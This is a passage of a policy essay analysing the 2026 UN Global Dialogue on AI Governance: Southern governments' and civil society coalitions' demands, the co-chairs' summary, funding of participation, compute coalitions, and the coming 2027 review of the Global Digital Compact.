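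The study's most useful idea is "functional equivalence", meaning that different mechanisms can achieve the same result. For example, ASEAN's voluntary standards and the EU's binding law might reduce bias in lending software equally well. ASEAN's members would then have less reason to copy the EU. Testing this would require comparing how the software treats borrowers in Jakarta and Berlin. Even if the average results matched, a borrower wronged by the software could enforce a binding law but not a voluntary standard.

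Policy documents record what governments say they will do, so they cannot establish that peer support works better than sanctions. They also do not all represent the South, since APEC includes the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and the G20 includes every member of the G7. According to the study, its "global majority" accounts for 62 percent of the world economy, which is close to the share usually given for APEC alone, including the United States.

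Of the four forums, only ASEAN and the African Union consist entirely of Southern countries. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, asks how the African Union can shape global rules when others control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts. Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, describes three "digital empires": the United States, China and the EU. Spiniello objects that in this account everyone else mainly receives rules, platforms or equipment. Spiniello presents the African Union's AI strategy, together with its texts on data and free expression, as a way for African governments to coordinate before a negotiation reaches its final stages, but does not call the African Union a fourth empire.

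The strategy's history supports this, because the African Union wanted it ready for UN talks on digital policy. African states also hold 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. But the Dialogue takes no votes, and a common position among 55 governments tends to be general. Coordinating in haste, as the African Union did on its strategy, may also limit the participation Effoduh wants.

### What Southern civil society asked for

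Three days before the Geneva meeting, two coalitions published their demands in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* describes the Forum as a coalition of 45 Southern organisations and the Alliance as a network of 26. The coalitions argue that AI has consolidated "neocolonial structures of development" and that American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Naming both countries avoids the common mistake of treating the problem as purely Western.

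TEDIC, a digital rights organisation in Paraguay, submitted recommendations through another coalition. Sequera Buzarquis explains in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* that these included regional meetings with real power over the Dialogue's agenda, and testimony from communities in their own languages. Developers would need a community's consent before training models on its language. Independent auditors would check credit, welfare and policing software before anyone used it. TEDIC rejects uncritical copying of the EU's AI Act but wants harmonised safety thresholds across borders. The two positions are compatible if Latin Americans help to set the thresholds.

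Paraguay's government voted against the UN panel in February. A Paraguayan delegate and an activist from TEDIC would both count as Southern voices in a record of who took part, although they want very different things from the UN.

The Geneva meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated text. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. The table compares these areas with the joint statement's five demands.

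| Demand in the joint statement | Closest point in the four areas of agreement |
|---|---|
| End "AI extractivism", the taking of Southern labour, minerals, land and water for other people's profit | None |
| Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties that gives richer countries heavier duties | More cooperation, with no division of duties |
| Address companies' impunity | None |
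| Govern data in a way that delivers equity between countries | Data listed among the things that poorer countries lack |
| Invest in global public computing power | Sustained investment, without saying who should own the machines |

The most successful demands were those that placed the fewest burdens on companies. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary calls for countries to gain the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. This is a gain for the South, and Southern governments had pressed for it. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue", and according to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety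 first. Some of civil society's losses in Geneva therefore reflected the priorities of Southern governments as well as Northern ones.

Guterres came closer to the demand on companies in November. He told the Security Council that AI makers must answer for their products as aircraft and drug makers do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Agenda, revision, money and subject matter

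Formally, small states control the Dialogue's agenda. The president of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, who choose the main topics. But the UN's own description shows that the four themes in Geneva largely regrouped seven subjects from the 2025 resolution. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that over half came from Africa and Asia, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Contributors could suggest priorities, but under headings that governments had already agreed.

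Southern governments helped shape those headings, since Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation of the resolution. Png's point that inclusion may leave the agenda unchanged therefore applies less to Southern states here than to the data workers and communities they govern. At the summits, the host government has the most influence. Sequera Buzarquis writes that civil society groups had no place in the negotiations in Paris or New Delhi.

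The co-chairs write the Dialogue's conclusions, which means that no state can veto them but also that none has agreed to act on them. Under the wicked-problem view, governance also needs regular revision. The panel's yearly reports provide for this, as does the resolution, which lets the Assembly decide later whether the two bodies should continue. But there are no rules to revise. A borrower refused a loan by faulty software cannot ask the panel, the Dialogue or any of the summits to reconsider her case, or even to find out how many others the software has refused.

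Who can attend depends on money. Under the resolution, the UN must support both bodies from existing resources, and travel funding for people from developing countries is left to voluntary donors, who must disclose what they give. Disclosure shows whom donors favour but does not fund anyone they overlook. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions found that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the Dialogue. They asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. An Indigenous association told of its speaking slot only a few days beforehand is unlikely to reach Geneva.

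Schoemaker adds that some governments cannot afford to send negotiators or lack the expertise to follow a technical process. A proposed Global Fund for AI would have $3 billion, about 1 percent of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. That would pay for many experts and their travel to negotiations, but for few data centres.

International talks address poor countries' lack of computing power without treating rich countries as obliged to share theirs. The participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of processors that governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours similar "compute coalitions" among willing countries and cites a Brazilian plan that supports 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Such coalitions can start without waiting for the United States or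 China, but their members will still have to buy most of the chips abroad.

The resolution covers data only in part. It lists open data as a subject for the Dialogue, whereas the five coalitions asked for collective privacy and for communities' right to decide how others reuse their data. The list omits trade. Data sovereignty was the first demand of the 2019 report, but the trade agreements that can restrict it remain with the World Trade Organization and the regional pacts.

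### Whether forums without powers are worth having

A forum without binding powers can still help a ministry with two officials. The panel gives the ministry a free review of the evidence, which two officials could not produce themselves and would otherwise have to get from a company or a larger government. Several participants in the Brookings discussion saw Geneva as Southern governments' first real chance to shape the direction of AI governance. One thought the UN could coordinate existing institutions, which is close to what supporters of polycentric governance want.

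Some Southern politicians do not want binding rules yet. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the Shanghai conference in July that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first have to take part in the AI economy. He might prefer a forum that offers training and partners to a treaty written now.

Schoemaker also argues that states have changed their behaviour under peer review that had no binding authority, citing the UN's reviews of human rights and the International Monetary Fund's yearly reviews of national economies. The second example gives the argument less support than it seems to, because the fund's members have a treaty obligation to take part in its reviews and many may one day need a loan from it, while nobody yet has a comparable reason to satisfy the Dialogue.

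Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, credit the Dialogue with bringing the concerns of grassroots groups into a high-level forum, but argue that researchers and communities documented many of the harms long ago and that action is lacking. Leaders are already interested in AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 of them raised it at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Aneja and Gupta also object that the Dialogue seldom identified who was responsible for a harm, and that it treated more AI as desirable in itself. A discussion about closing gaps in access has no clear place for a village that does not want an automated welfare system.

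A stronger criticism, close to Floridi's of declarations, is that such forums absorb dissent by allowing governments to say they have consulted their critics. If this were true, critics would press less hard after getting a seat, or governments would cite the Dialogue when they refuse to act. There is little sign so far that critics are pressing less hard. Within a month of the meeting, the five coalitions had published a longer list of demands, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. The evidence from Geneva is that their dissent went largely unanswered, which is a different fault and easier to correct.

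The co-chairs could publish the main requests they received, what they did with each and why. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting where participants similarly asked for more openness about how submissions shape the agenda. Publishing this record would require few resources. It would not force any company to change, but it would show whether a demand failed because governments opposed it or because nobody discussed it.

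### The 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted by consensus in September 2024, is a framework for cooperation on digital technology, not a treaty. The panel and the Dialogue both originated in it, and its review, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, will affect whether they survive. The panel's members have terms until February 2029, but participants in the Brookings discussion understood the Dialogue's present mandate to cover only one more meeting. Before the review, the co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This would be the first text from the process negotiated by states.

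Schoemaker thinks the review's scope matters most. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, while a wide one would also examine arrangements such as Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, and hear from countries outside them about how the arrangements affect them. Schoemaker works for the United Nations University and recommends a larger role for it, which gives Schoemaker an interest in a wide review. The argument is still sound, because the General Assembly is the only place where a country invited to none of these arrangements can comment on all of them.

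The review could also reopen the question of what counts as harm. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, warn that powerful states and companies could spread their own values through AI rules and products. They also warn of hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make others understand a wrong because the accepted terms don't describe it. Herders experience this when they lose seasonal grazing because a land register has no category for it. Gwagwa and Mollema propose that states first reach consensus on the main benefits and harms, including those experienced in the South, and then on coordination and essential standards.

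That order would meet much of the decolonial demand, but consensus gives every government a veto, including the one that called the panel an overreach. The Assembly can also act by majority. In 2019 it voted, against American and European opposition, to start work on a cybercrime treaty, and five years later it adopted the text without a vote. Human rights groups say that treaty gives governments too much power to spy on people, so a binding text is not necessarily better. Five years is also much longer than the one year Guterres has asked for. A majority could start work on an AI treaty in the same way, but the treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. The United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power the panel counted, could stay out.
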